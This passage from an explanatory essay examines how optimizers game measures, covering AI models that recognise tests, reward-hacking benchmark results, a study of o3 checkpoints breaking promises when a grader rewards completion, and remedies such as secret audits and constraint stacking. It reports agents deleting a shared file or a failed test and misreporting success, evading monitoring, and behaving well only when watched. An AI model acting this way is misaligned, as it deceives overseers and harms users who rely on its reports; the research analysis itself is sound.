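Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the epidemic and blood sugar simulations, penalties on single actions did little more than reproduce the baseline, while occupancy penalties improved on it. The choice between chi-squared and KL made less difference. In RLHF, chi-squared led by 0.13, which is less than the variation between KL runs. Single-action and occupancy penalties are equivalent in RLHF because the researchers treated a complete answer as a single action. They expected the two to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

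The table shows each method at its best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward. A developer would have to estimate r from a sample of baseline behavior, which can miss rare disasters. Suppose r is 0.8 and the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 on all but one step in a million, where the reward is minus a million. A sample of 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of containing no such step, so the estimate of r will probably still be about 0.8. With the disasters included, the standard deviation is about 1,000, and the correlation is below 0.001 if the disasters are unrelated to the proxy. With these numbers, the formula no longer rules out a large loss.

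## AI models that can tell what is being measured

A sample of behavior can miss rare disasters by chance, or because the system behaves differently while it is being sampled. AI companies rely on tests for misconduct, and recent language models often notice signs that they are being tested. A low rate of misconduct in these tests could therefore mean that a model behaves well everywhere, or only that it behaves well when it expects someone to check.

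### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved this way because of ordinary software. US rules limited their nitrogen oxide emissions to 0.07 grams per mile. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where a car stands on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds. According to a notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued on September 18, 2015, the software detected a test from inputs such as the car's speed and steering wheel position, and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. On the road, it used a setting that released 10 to 40 times the permitted amount.

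Volkswagen's emissions results were accurate only for cars in a laboratory. If regulators had halved the limit, Volkswagen would have had to change only the setting its cars used during tests.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring exhaust on the road with portable equipment. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update, but regulators tested them again and found little improvement. The company admitted what it had done only after regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesel models.

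Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that changed how the cars ran during emissions tests, and investigators could look for it in the code. A language model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, and nobody can find such a rule simply by reading the model's parameters.

### How recognition lowers the measured rate

Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate m_t when it takes a situation for a test and at a rate m_r when it takes it for real use. It recognizes a share s of actual tests, and it mistakes a share f of real cases for tests. Then

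measured rate = s × m_t + (1 − s) × m_r

real rate = f × m_t + (1 − f) × m_r

and subtracting the first from the second gives

real rate − measured rate = (s − f) × (m_r − m_t)

The measurement is therefore misleading only if the model can distinguish tests from real use and behaves differently in the two. The following table assumes that the model never misbehaves in cases it classifies as tests, misbehaves in 10% of the others, and misclassifies 5% of real cases as tests.

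| Tests the model recognizes | Measured misconduct | Real misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The measured rate falls by almost 99% as the model gets better at recognizing tests, while real misconduct stays the same.

Some current models very often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Considering a possibility is weaker than believing it, so s is not necessarily 0.96. If a model is just as suspicious in real use, s equals f and its measured rate is accurate. Judging whether the suspicion matters requires knowing how it affects the model's behavior.

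### Misconduct rates in December 2026

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, launched a public tracker on December 1, 2026. One of its benchmarks measures reward hacking, which here means an agent cheating to complete an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

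Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the score as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. These are some of the results from the tracker and from Faisal's article:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
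| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal reports that Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. Some of the 25 scenarios presumably have several variants, because if there were only 125 runs (25 × 5), no whole number of cheating runs would give 1.1% or 4.1%.

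The published uncertainty is a better guide than a guess at the number of runs. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, which is what one would get from

0.041 × 0.959 / 0.0168² ≈ 140 independent runs

If the data on GPT-6.2 Astra are equally informative, its score corresponds to roughly one cheating run in 140, with a 95% interval from 0.02% to 3.9%. That is hard to distinguish from six in 140, because two models with the same cheating rate would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The benchmark therefore doesn't clearly separate Astra from Fable 5.2, but chance cannot explain the gap between either model and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

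Repeated runs also provide little evidence about situations outside the benchmark. If Gray Swan had drawn the 25 scenarios at random from a larger collection and Astra had cheated in only one, the share of that collection in which Astra sometimes cheats could be anywhere from 0.1% to 20%.

According to Faisal, Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but a model can still recognize a scenario as a test without having trained on it.

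### How much the rate depends on the test

Other recent measurements of cheating differ widely. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs individually. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks, or 26.1% without cheating. Cheating was therefore involved in 37.1% of successful runs, and these passes made up about 15% of all runs with those instructions. Earlier audits of a cybersecurity benchmark had reported cheating in 3.4% of successful runs and 0.3% of all runs. The 15% figure is about 50 times the earlier rate for all runs, though the audits covered different models and may have defined cheating differently.

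Telling the models not to cheat helped, but not reliably. Under the strictest instructions, the overall tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Four models cheated more when given an instruction against it. Some of the remaining cheating shifted to a different method, as in Yudkowsky's heroin example.

How cheating is defined can change the result of a test. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra had to play chess as a test of its own ability. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed it. Hoang then added a file that defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own reasoning, and Astra did not use the engine in any of five games. The original behavior may have been partly a misunderstanding, but a model that complies once a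 rule is explicit enough for a grader to enforce would produce the same results. Five games are too few to establish that the rate of engine use is low, but enough to show that the wording made a large difference.

An agent's behavior can also depend on the agents around it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted then cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An auditor who tested agents one at a time could measure a rate near 2% and approve a system in which the rate is far higher. This gap can arise even if the agents don't suspect a test, because working alone is a different situation from working among agents that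 cheat.

Measurements of ordinary use avoid the problem of artificial scenarios. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of them, and severe cases of evading monitoring in another 2% or so. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. These figures show that misconduct also occurs outside benchmarks, but they aren't comparable with Gray Swan's because the models, tasks and definitions differ.

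### Two explanations for a low rate

The simplest explanation for a score like 0.8% is that training has made the model less willing to cheat. AISI's earlier tests offer some support for this. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute concluded cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not just on its capability. If so, better training could lower the rate even as capability rises. The drop in Anthropic's score on Gray Swan's benchmark, from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5, fits this explanation.

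It also fits another explanation, that models have become better at doing what they think graders reward. Such a model avoids cheating when it expects a grader to penalize cheating, but may cheat when it expects a grader to reward the result. Training can encourage this because penalizing the misconduct that a monitor detects can favor misconduct that it misses (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*).

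This ambiguity is central to the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of the model in Gray Swan's table. OpenAI described Astra as the most aligned model available. *GPT-6 Astra*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that it is unclear what "most aligned" means or how anyone measured it. OpenAI checks whether a model is thinking about its graders by having a second model read its written reasoning. Astra succeeds more often than an earlier model on a cybersecurity benchmark while writing far less, so *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, another LessWrong essay, suggests that Astra may suspect it is being tested without writing this down. This is possible, but brevity is weak evidence for it, because a model that had only become more efficient would also write less.

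Asking the model doesn't settle the question either. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have sincerely thought the rules allowed it.

### Training two copies on opposite beliefs

The two explanations predict different outcomes when the model's beliefs about the grader change. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) built a test on this difference in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so a high score alone doesn't qualify. The agents in Pan and colleagues' simulations were not reward-seeking by this definition, because they exploited flawed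 objectives with no notion of a grader.

One could try stating the grader's preference in the prompt. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. An OpenAI model returns an even number. But a capable model may suspect that such a statement is a test. GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code that the user wanted. This could reflect loyalty to the user or a guess about what the real grader rewards.

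Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through training:

1. They described a fictional world in which the grader prefers one behavior and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. A second description swapped the two preferences.
2. A language model expanded each description into thousands of documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. Each copy of the tested model trained on about 20 million tokens of these.
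3. They trained one copy of the model on each set of documents.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behavior.

For a behavior f, the result is

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and the other authority doesn't) − (rate of f when the other authority wants f and the grader doesn't)

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader's preferences and negative if it follows the other authority's. The documents describe what each authority prefers but never how AI models act, so the copies can't be imitating an example.

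The documents need to describe a second authority because, when earlier ones described only one, models inferred what the others wanted. For instance, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. A model that cares only about users could likewise follow the grader because it assumes the grader rewards what users like.

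To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority in every comparison. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training and the original model's existing preference for the grader. A small positive gap is therefore inconclusive, and changes in the gap are more informative than its absolute size.

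### Broken promises

The researchers applied the method to checkpoints, or intermediate versions, of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025. The checkpoints came from a reinforcement learning run meant to improve capabilities and had received no safety training, so they differ from the o3 released to the public.

In the main test of honesty, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool. The model needs that tool to complete its programming task, so it must either break the promise or admit failure. The table compares the results with those expected from three idealized models.

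| Model | Breaks promise if grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Breaks promise if grader rewards honesty and leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest | rarely | rarely |
| Follows leadership | rarely | often |
| Follows the grader | often | rarely |
| Early o3 checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late o3 checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint closely matches the model that follows the grader. Its gap is 78 percentage points, compared with 16 for the early one. Believing that the grader rewards completion multiplies the odds of a broken promise by about 68 in the late checkpoint and by about 2 in the early one. Each percentage comes from about 300 runs, so sampling error is only a few points.

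The late checkpoint's 87% rate of broken promises was about the same before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't teach it to deceive. The other copy changed more. It mostly stopped breaking promises once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its documents described a leadership that wanted the task completed at all costs.

In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made both copies more honest, regardless of who the documents said wanted it. This would affect the individual percentages more than the gap between the copies, because both read about the same subject.

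In a second test, the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified figures in a regulatory report. Its beliefs about the grader again made little difference early in training but a large difference later.

The checkpoints sometimes explained their choice. In one run, the late checkpoint recalled that OpenAI's leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure even when the task gets done. It reasoned that the grader would run the program's tests and fail the checkpoint if it stopped, so it made the promise and then broke it. The researchers say they picked such examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common the behavior is.

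### Coding style as a neutral test

Honesty tests could mislead if other factors give models strong tendencies toward or against honesty. Højmark and colleagues therefore also used three coding style choices with little moral significance, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints, covering every pair of authorities and both directions of preference, and tested them on 14 sets of tasks.

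On average, the preference for the grader over users, leadership or European law grew during training, while preferences in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little. This is evidence against the idea that later checkpoints merely absorbed the documents better, because that should have widened the gaps for every authority. The trend was clear on short programming tasks and in the broken-promise setting, but mixed on two other sets of tasks that the researchers examined closely.

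They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained by reinforcement learning to cheat on programming tasks. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b followed the grader's preferred style much more than the original did, and the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b adopted cheating more strongly than Kimi K2.5 did.

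The fictional documents never mentioned the cheats that these models had learned, so the models seem to have acquired a broader tendency to satisfy graders. But the 86 points concern a choice between two ways of writing a loop, and don't show that the model would deceive someone to satisfy the grader.

### Objections to the test

The most important limitation is the lack of safety training. After capability training, developers spend much of their effort getting models to follow their intentions, and that training could reverse the pattern. The original gpt-oss-120b had been through safety training when OpenAI released it and still had a gap of 33 points, which is some evidence against a complete reversal. But that figure again concerns coding style, where safety training does little to discourage a model from catering to the grader.

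Safety training could also fail by teaching a reward-seeking model that graders reward honesty in certain situations, without making it value honesty. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. They describe this evidence as preliminary.

The models may also not have believed the documents. A strict company policy on quotation marks is implausible, and a model that dismissed everything about OpenAI's leadership would appear to follow the grader by default. Documents about the leadership did change the behavior of the version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please the leadership, which partly answers this objection. The objection is also weaker for the honesty test, where it is quite believable that the leadership wants honesty and an automatic grader rewards finished tasks.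 The late checkpoint broke 87% of its promises in that condition.

Finding no gap would be harder to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably, so a small gap in a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to instill the belief. Like ordinary safety tests, this one may also become less reliable as models improve, because they may detect that the belief was implanted.

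The method also only compares one grader preference with another, so it doesn't test what a model does when it believes that nobody is grading. It therefore doesn't measure m_r − m_t, the difference between behavior in apparent real use and in apparent tests. A large grader gap makes such a difference more likely, since it shows that the model's honesty depends on the grader's preference.

### Evidence from other models

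Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the model's reward in training and changed its behavior, mainly in style and presentation. Anthropic saw no egregious increase in misbehavior. This result is much milder than the one for o3, and it suggests that a model can take graders into account without its honesty depending on them.

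Reinforcement learning also doesn't always produce cheating quickly. *Investigating reward hacking*, by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes fine-tuning two open-weight models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, on examples of exploits in programming tasks and then testing them on 13 new types of exploit. When asked to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI had earlier observed that Qwen learned to cheat slowly under reinforcement learning, and speculates that this is related to how rarely it used exploits without being asked.

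Two models with about the same ability to find exploits differed at least fivefold in how often they used them unprompted, which is evidence that reward hacking is not an automatic result of optimization. The finding bears less directly on reward-seeking, which EleutherAI did not measure. Both models are also small by current standards, and training a much larger model for much longer gives it many more chances to be rewarded for cheating.

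## Whether constraints can be repaired

A developer that catches a model cheating on its tests can forbid that kind of cheating, hide the tests better, or take away the access that made the cheating possible. Regulators have similar options when a bank or an advertising platform finds a way around a limit. Some of these repairs fail against a more capable optimizer, but others could last.

### Adding constraints as loopholes appear

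In Yudkowsky's heroin example, every patch leads the AI to a nearby strategy that the patch does not cover. *Chaining the evil genie* (2022), by the forum writer titotal, argues that such examples don't prove patching hopeless, because each remaining loophole may be harder to use than the last. Suppose an AI needs more capability to take over the world under a set of constraints than without them. If people add constraints until the capability required is far beyond that of the first advanced systems, those systems are safe even though a loophole exists.

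titotal's example is an AI that may build at most a million paperclips, for under $10,000, within a year, without causing any human death or shortening the lives of any group by more than ten years. The constraints cover for one another. An AI with only the cap might hide for decades and build up its power, so that nobody could switch it off before it finished. The one-year limit rules that out. With only the time limit, it might release self-replicating machines that kept working after the year ended, but those would almost certainly kill someone.

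Besides making harm difficult, the cap removes most of the incentive for it. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible could gain a great deal by seizing the world's resources, while one that needs only a million would gain almost nothing. In the earlier model with activities a and b, the cap corresponds to removing the optimizer's gain from b, which keeps harm low at every level of capability. However, the system has to pursue the capped goal, and titotal acknowledges that the argument doesn't explain how to train one that does.

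Marklund and colleagues also accept that designers can usually patch a failure once they identify it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. Patching works well when failures are visible and reversible, as in the hide-and-seek simulation, but a bad enough failure leaves no chance to patch it.

### How much margin a constraint buys

Suppose a system can use any harmful route whose difficulty doesn't exceed its capability. The easiest route starts with a difficulty of 1, and each constraint doubles the difficulty of the easiest remaining route. Ten constraints then stop a system with a capability of 1,000. A system 30 times as capable gets past them, but 15 constraints would stop it. Adding constraints works well here because each one offsets a doubling of capability.

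The margin still runs out if people stop adding constraints. If capability grows by 30% a year, it catches up with each doubling of difficulty in 2.6 years. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) derives the same arithmetic for institutions such as patent offices, where AI-written submissions could overwhelm human reviewers. If the workload grows by 30% a year and review capacity otherwise stays constant, doubling that capacity postpones overload by 2.6 years. A permanent 95% cut in the workload postpones it by only 11.4 years.

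The doubling also assumes that every constraint has its own weakness. Suppose instead that they all rely on one log of the system's actions, and that altering the log has a difficulty of 50.

| Constraints | Easiest route with separate weaknesses | Easiest route with a shared log |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 50 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 50 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 50 |

With the shared log, adding constraints beyond the sixth doesn't help. Once 20 constraints are in place, the easiest route has a difficulty of 50, and a thousand more constraints would leave it there. Making the log a hundred times harder to alter would raise it to 5,000.

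Lumpyproletariat, a commenter on titotal's post, expected most constraints to share weaknesses because the same people or culture devise them. An invader with a new method of getting past medieval France's pikemen might get past its archers and walls too. titotal replied that conquering medieval France in one second would be nearly impossible by any method. That answer works for limits on something every method needs, such as time or money, but not for a list of banned methods. The time limit also has to actually hold, and titotal notes that an AI might tamper with the clock.

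Dung and Mai (2025) make a similar point with probabilities in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, independently, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as for a single technique.

Even an unlikely common cause of failure can greatly reduce the benefit of adding more techniques. Suppose each technique fails 10% of the time overall, and a condition with a probability of 1% defeats all of them. Outside that condition, they fail independently. Two techniques then fail together in 1.8% of cases, and ten fail together in 1.0%, so the last eight add little. An optimizer can also search for failures instead of waiting for them to occur by chance. If one plan in 10 billion gets past ten independent safeguards, an optimizer that can examine a trillion plans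 will find about 100 that do.

Dung and Mai considered seven techniques for aligning AI systems and seven conditions that might defeat them. They judged that RLHF and two related methods, which use feedback from AI systems or from weaker supervisors, would all fail under the same five conditions. One of these is that models learn early in training to fake good behavior. Less similar techniques shared fewer failure conditions. For example, deb、ates between AI systems in front of a human judge shared only one with methods that alter a model's internal representations. These judgments, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, come from theoretical analysis, not experiments.

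Patent fees show how hard it is to choose good constraints. According to Naito, applicants made fewer claims after the European Patent Office introduced fees for excess claims in 2008, but kept the same breadth of protection. Naito proposes scoring several features together, such as the number of claims, the length of the text and the number of references, because reducing one tends to increase another. Naito expects this to postpone evasion rather than prevent it, since language models can already rewrite a document to meet a limit while preserving its scope.

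### Hiding what counts

Secrecy addresses a different problem, which is that a system may behave well only when it recognizes a test. If an auditor randomly samples cases from real use after the system has acted, the system cannot treat those cases differently from the rest. The measured rate of misconduct is then accurate apart from sampling error, however capable the system is.

This recovers only information that the auditor's records contain. A surprise inspection of British banks' balance sheets would have missed the guaranteed bills, just as a scheduled one would have.

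An auditor can also hide how much each part of a measure counts. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that examiners should not let students know which part of a subject an exam would cover. *“Teaching to the Test” in the NCLB Era* (2014) found that American students did better on skills that had counted for more in earlier state tests, which suggests that teachers concentrated on those skills.

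Ederer and colleagues model an employee who has two tasks and privately knows which is easier. The employer wants effort on both. If pay is an announced weighted sum of results, no weights get both the employees who find the first task easier and those who find the second easier to work on both tasks, even if employees may choose from a menu of contracts. The employer can instead commit to picking one of two formulas at random, each of which favors a different task. A risk-averse employee then works on both tasks as insurance against either formula being picked.

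Suppose an employee has ten hours and produces 1.1 units an hour on the easier task and 1 unit an hour on the other. If every unit earns the same pay, the employee spends all ten hours on the easier task. If the employer instead pays for only one task, chosen by a coin flip after the work is done, the best split depends on how the employee values pay. An employee whose satisfaction grows with the square root of pay does best with 5.2 hours on the easier task and 4.8 on the other. An employee who cares only about average pay still spends all ten hours on the easier task.

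Whether randomizing the weights works depends on the optimizer's attitude to risk as well as its ignorance of the weights. Ederer and colleagues prove that some announced scheme does better than a random one if the employee isn't risk-averse enough, if the employee has no private information about the tasks, or if the employer doesn't value balanced effort enough.

The condition on risk is a serious obstacle for AI training, because standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward. If the score is a weighted sum, its average under random weights equals the score under the average weights:

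E[w₁x₁ + w₂x₂] = E[w₁]x₁ + E[w₂]x₂

An optimizer that maximizes the average therefore behaves as if the developer had announced the average weights. Random checks can still help if the penalty isn't a weighted sum. Suppose an auditor of the two-department university picks one department at random, in proportion to its applicants, and charges a fine equal to the size of the gap there. The masked policy has gaps of −1/2 in A and +1 in B, so the expected fine is (2/3) × (1/2) + (1/3) × 1 = 2/3. If the auditor treated a negative gap as a credit, the expected fine would be zero.

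### When secrecy helps enforcement

Keeping checks secret can also backfire when they are rare. *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2004) compares school tests to police patrols. Suppose there are 100 roads, speeding is worth 1 to a driver, and the fine is 10. With five patrols in secret locations, the expected fine is only 0.5, so everyone speeds. If the police announce the locations, drivers slow down on those five roads. With 20 secret patrols, the expected fine is 2 and nobody speeds, while announcing the locations would stop speeding on only 20 roads.

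An AI developer that can check only a small fraction of real use may similarly get more deterrence from announcing that it checks every case of one dangerous kind. A model also has to learn that violations are penalized before a small chance of detection can affect its behavior.

*Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports a field experiment in Chile that randomly varied how officials inspected vendors who sold fish illegally, and used mystery shoppers to find out what the vendors were selling. Predictable visits worked less well than unpredictable ones, and frequent visits worked less well than occasional ones. According to the Cato Institute's brief on the research, also titled *Slippery Fish*, frequent visits apparently let vendors learn the routine faster, and the vendors responded by hiding and freezing more of the illegal fish.

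### Why training on hidden results exposes them

An AI system can adapt to a hidden measure without seeing it. If the hidden score is a weighted sum of ten quantities, the scores of ten sufficiently different policies are enough to calculate the weights. Training can adapt the system without this calculation, because it strengthens whatever behavior raises the score. The measure then becomes part of the objective, and the system can score higher by exploiting the measure's errors.

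Choosing between models has a milder version of this effect. Suppose a developer trains 50 versions of a model that each misbehave in 5% of cases, independently of one another, and tests them on the same 200 hidden cases. The version with the lowest measured rate will typically score about 2%, although its true rate is still 5%, as a new set of cases would show.

Wahi therefore recommends that whatever proposes changes to a system get only restricted feedback from the test data, and that developers keep a final test set untouched. Even summary scores can leak information if developers repeatedly use them to decide when to stop. Frequently replacing the test cases helps against memorization, but it doesn't correct for a judge's bias if the same judge grades the new cases. A panel of judges may not correct for it, since its members can share a preference for long answers or familiar phrasing.

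Wahi also describes canaries, such as a test case whose official answer is deliberately wrong. A model that gives this answer may have seen the answer key. Such cases are useful only for detection, because a model trained not to give the official answers to them might learn to recognize them and keep using the key on other cases.

### A random filter on outputs

Randomness can also restrict what a system may produce, without any secrecy. *How to safely use an optimizer*, an essay on LessWrong, considers a powerful system that may pursue a hidden goal while solving a problem. Suppose the problem has S acceptable solutions, D of which are dangerous. The operator picks a random function that assigns each possible output one of m numbers, and accepts only solutions with one particular number. Each solution has a 1/m chance of passing, so:

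- the chance that any dangerous solution passes is at most D/m;
- the chance that no acceptable solution passes is at most m/S.

With S = 10³⁰, D = 10¹⁰ and m = 10²⁰, both chances are at most one in 10 billion. A dangerous solution that passes the filter probably doesn't exist, so the system probably can't find one, even if it knows the function and however well it searches. If the operator makes the filter so strict that only about one acceptable solution remains, the result resembles a quantilizer's random choice among high-scoring actions.

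However, nobody knows S or D. If the system returns no answer, the operator may be tempted to loosen the filter. A deceptive system could exploit this by withholding answers until the filter admits a dangerous one. The essay suggests comparing several systems to prevent this, but concedes that they might all adopt the same strategy.

Dangerous solutions also have to be rare. One commenter imagined a plan for cancer research that leaves a database with its default password, which lets outsiders steal the AI model. If a tenth of the acceptable plans contain such a flaw, about a tenth of those that pass the filter will contain it too.

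### Constraining the decision rule

A rule-level constraint, which Yang and colleagues recommend as a defense against masking, can avoid the problem of measurement altogether. In their university example, the simplest method is to give the part of the program that makes the decision only the applicant's department. The chance of admission is then a function α(x) of the department x alone, so the gap between the groups in each department is α(x) − α(x) = 0. This holds for any optimizer and requires no sample of decisions.

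It also reduces the number of graduates. With 30 places, the best policy of this kind produces 15, while the masked policy produces 25. The guarantee covers only the departments the program uses. If the university lets an optimizer divide applicants into finer and finer categories, some categories may consist almost entirely of one group.

Some rules about decisions work less well. In Yang and colleagues' example, masking relies on chance, since the university admits half of group 0 in department A at random. A regulator might respond by requiring the university to treat identical applicants identically. Yang and colleagues expect this to fail, because no two real applicants are identical in every recorded detail. The optimizer could replace the coin flip with an unimportant detail, for instance by admitting applicants with even application numbers.

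The same approach can restrict an agent's actions. If the electricity provider in Marklund and colleagues' example denies its coding agent access to the safety thresholds and the simulator, the number of outages becomes more informative. The provider could go further and judge the agent by how closely its actions match those of human engineers, instead of by their outcomes. The agent would then gain nothing from finding a new way to reduce the number of outages, but it also couldn't discover improvements that the engineers had missed.

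### Rules inside a neural network

Developers can restrict a program's inputs or an agent's permissions because they write that part of the system themselves. Restricting the rule a neural network has learned is much harder because the network's parameters are hard to interpret.

Suppose a lender forbids its network to use an applicant's sex, but other inputs reveal it. Inside the network, one signal, u, is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A second signal, v, equals u for women and 1 − u for men. Neither signal is correlated with sex, and neither is any weighted sum of the two, so a linear test of the network's internal activity doesn't detect sex. Yet the network can favor women by approving applicants whose two signals match.

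A better test would catch this particular code, but an internal test is still a measurement, and it guarantees something about the rule only if its error is small for every rule the network could learn. If developers also train the network to pass the test, they push it toward rules that the test misses. Dung and Mai raise this concern about methods that alter a model's internal representations, which might teach the model to deceive more effectively when combined with training.

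### The cost of limiting actions

Limits on individual actions can also miss harmful plans, because a plan may be harmful even if every step in it is harmless. People can check a list of 50 permitted actions, but not the roughly 10³⁴ different sequences of 20 steps that the list allows.

The tightest limits also remove much of the reason for using an advanced system. Mauricio, another commenter on titotal's post, objected that an AI that considers only the next minute would probably be bad at long-term planning. titotal replied that generous limits could still help. A cap of a trillion paperclips, for example, would barely restrict a manufacturer but would remove most of what an AI could gain from a takeover. This works for goals with countable units, but the equivalent for running a company or a research program is less clear.

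Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for the performance or money lost by making AI safe. Competition makes this loss matter more. In their example, AI systems as weak as those of 2010 couldn't cause a catastrophe, but a proposal to build nothing stronger would fail because many developers would ignore it.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

There is little recent evidence on how rule-level limits perform in practice. The most encouraging result comes from Imana and colleagues, whose split advertising budget usually outperformed Meta's system, so a rule-level limit doesn't always reduce usefulness. They did not test whether this advantage persists as optimizers become more capable.

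Wahi describes a system in which mechanical checks can reject a proposed change to a prompt even if an AI reviewer has approved it. A format check can determine whether an answer is in the right format, but it provides little evidence about whether the answer is correct. Wahi presents the system as a practical design rather than proof that such checks catch every failure.

Naito's proposal for patent offices and similar institutions includes a cap on the hours that reviewers work in each period, so that a flood of submissions can't force them to rush. The cap holds no matter what applicants submit. But if accepted submissions require more time on average than the cap allows, the backlog grows without limit. If demand for reviews keeps growing at a constant percentage rate, the office can keep the backlog bounded only by accepting an ever smaller share of that demand. Excess demand then causes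 delays or refusals instead of worse reviews.

Naito simulated the full design, which combines this cap with the scoring system and limits on submissions. The design postponed overload by a median of three years compared with better supervision alone. In most runs, this advantage disappeared if the design's effect on workload faded within about six years. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the simulation used assumed growth rates rather than data from a real office.

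### What each remedy assumes about the optimizer

| Remedy | What has to be true of the optimizer | Effect of greater capability |
|---|---|---|
| More constraints | It can't manage the easiest remaining route | Directly weakens the remedy |
| A capped goal | It really pursues the capped goal | Little effect if the goal is right |
| Random weights in a score | It avoids risk | Doesn't make an optimizer avoid risk |
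| Secret checks of real use | It can't predict which cases auditors will check | Helps it find clues |
| A random filter | It can't change the filter or get the operator to loosen it | Helps it manipulate the operator |
| Approved inputs only | It can't add inputs or bypass the program | Helps it find flaws in the program |
| Restricted actions | No sequence of actions open to it does serious harm | Helps it find harmful sequences |

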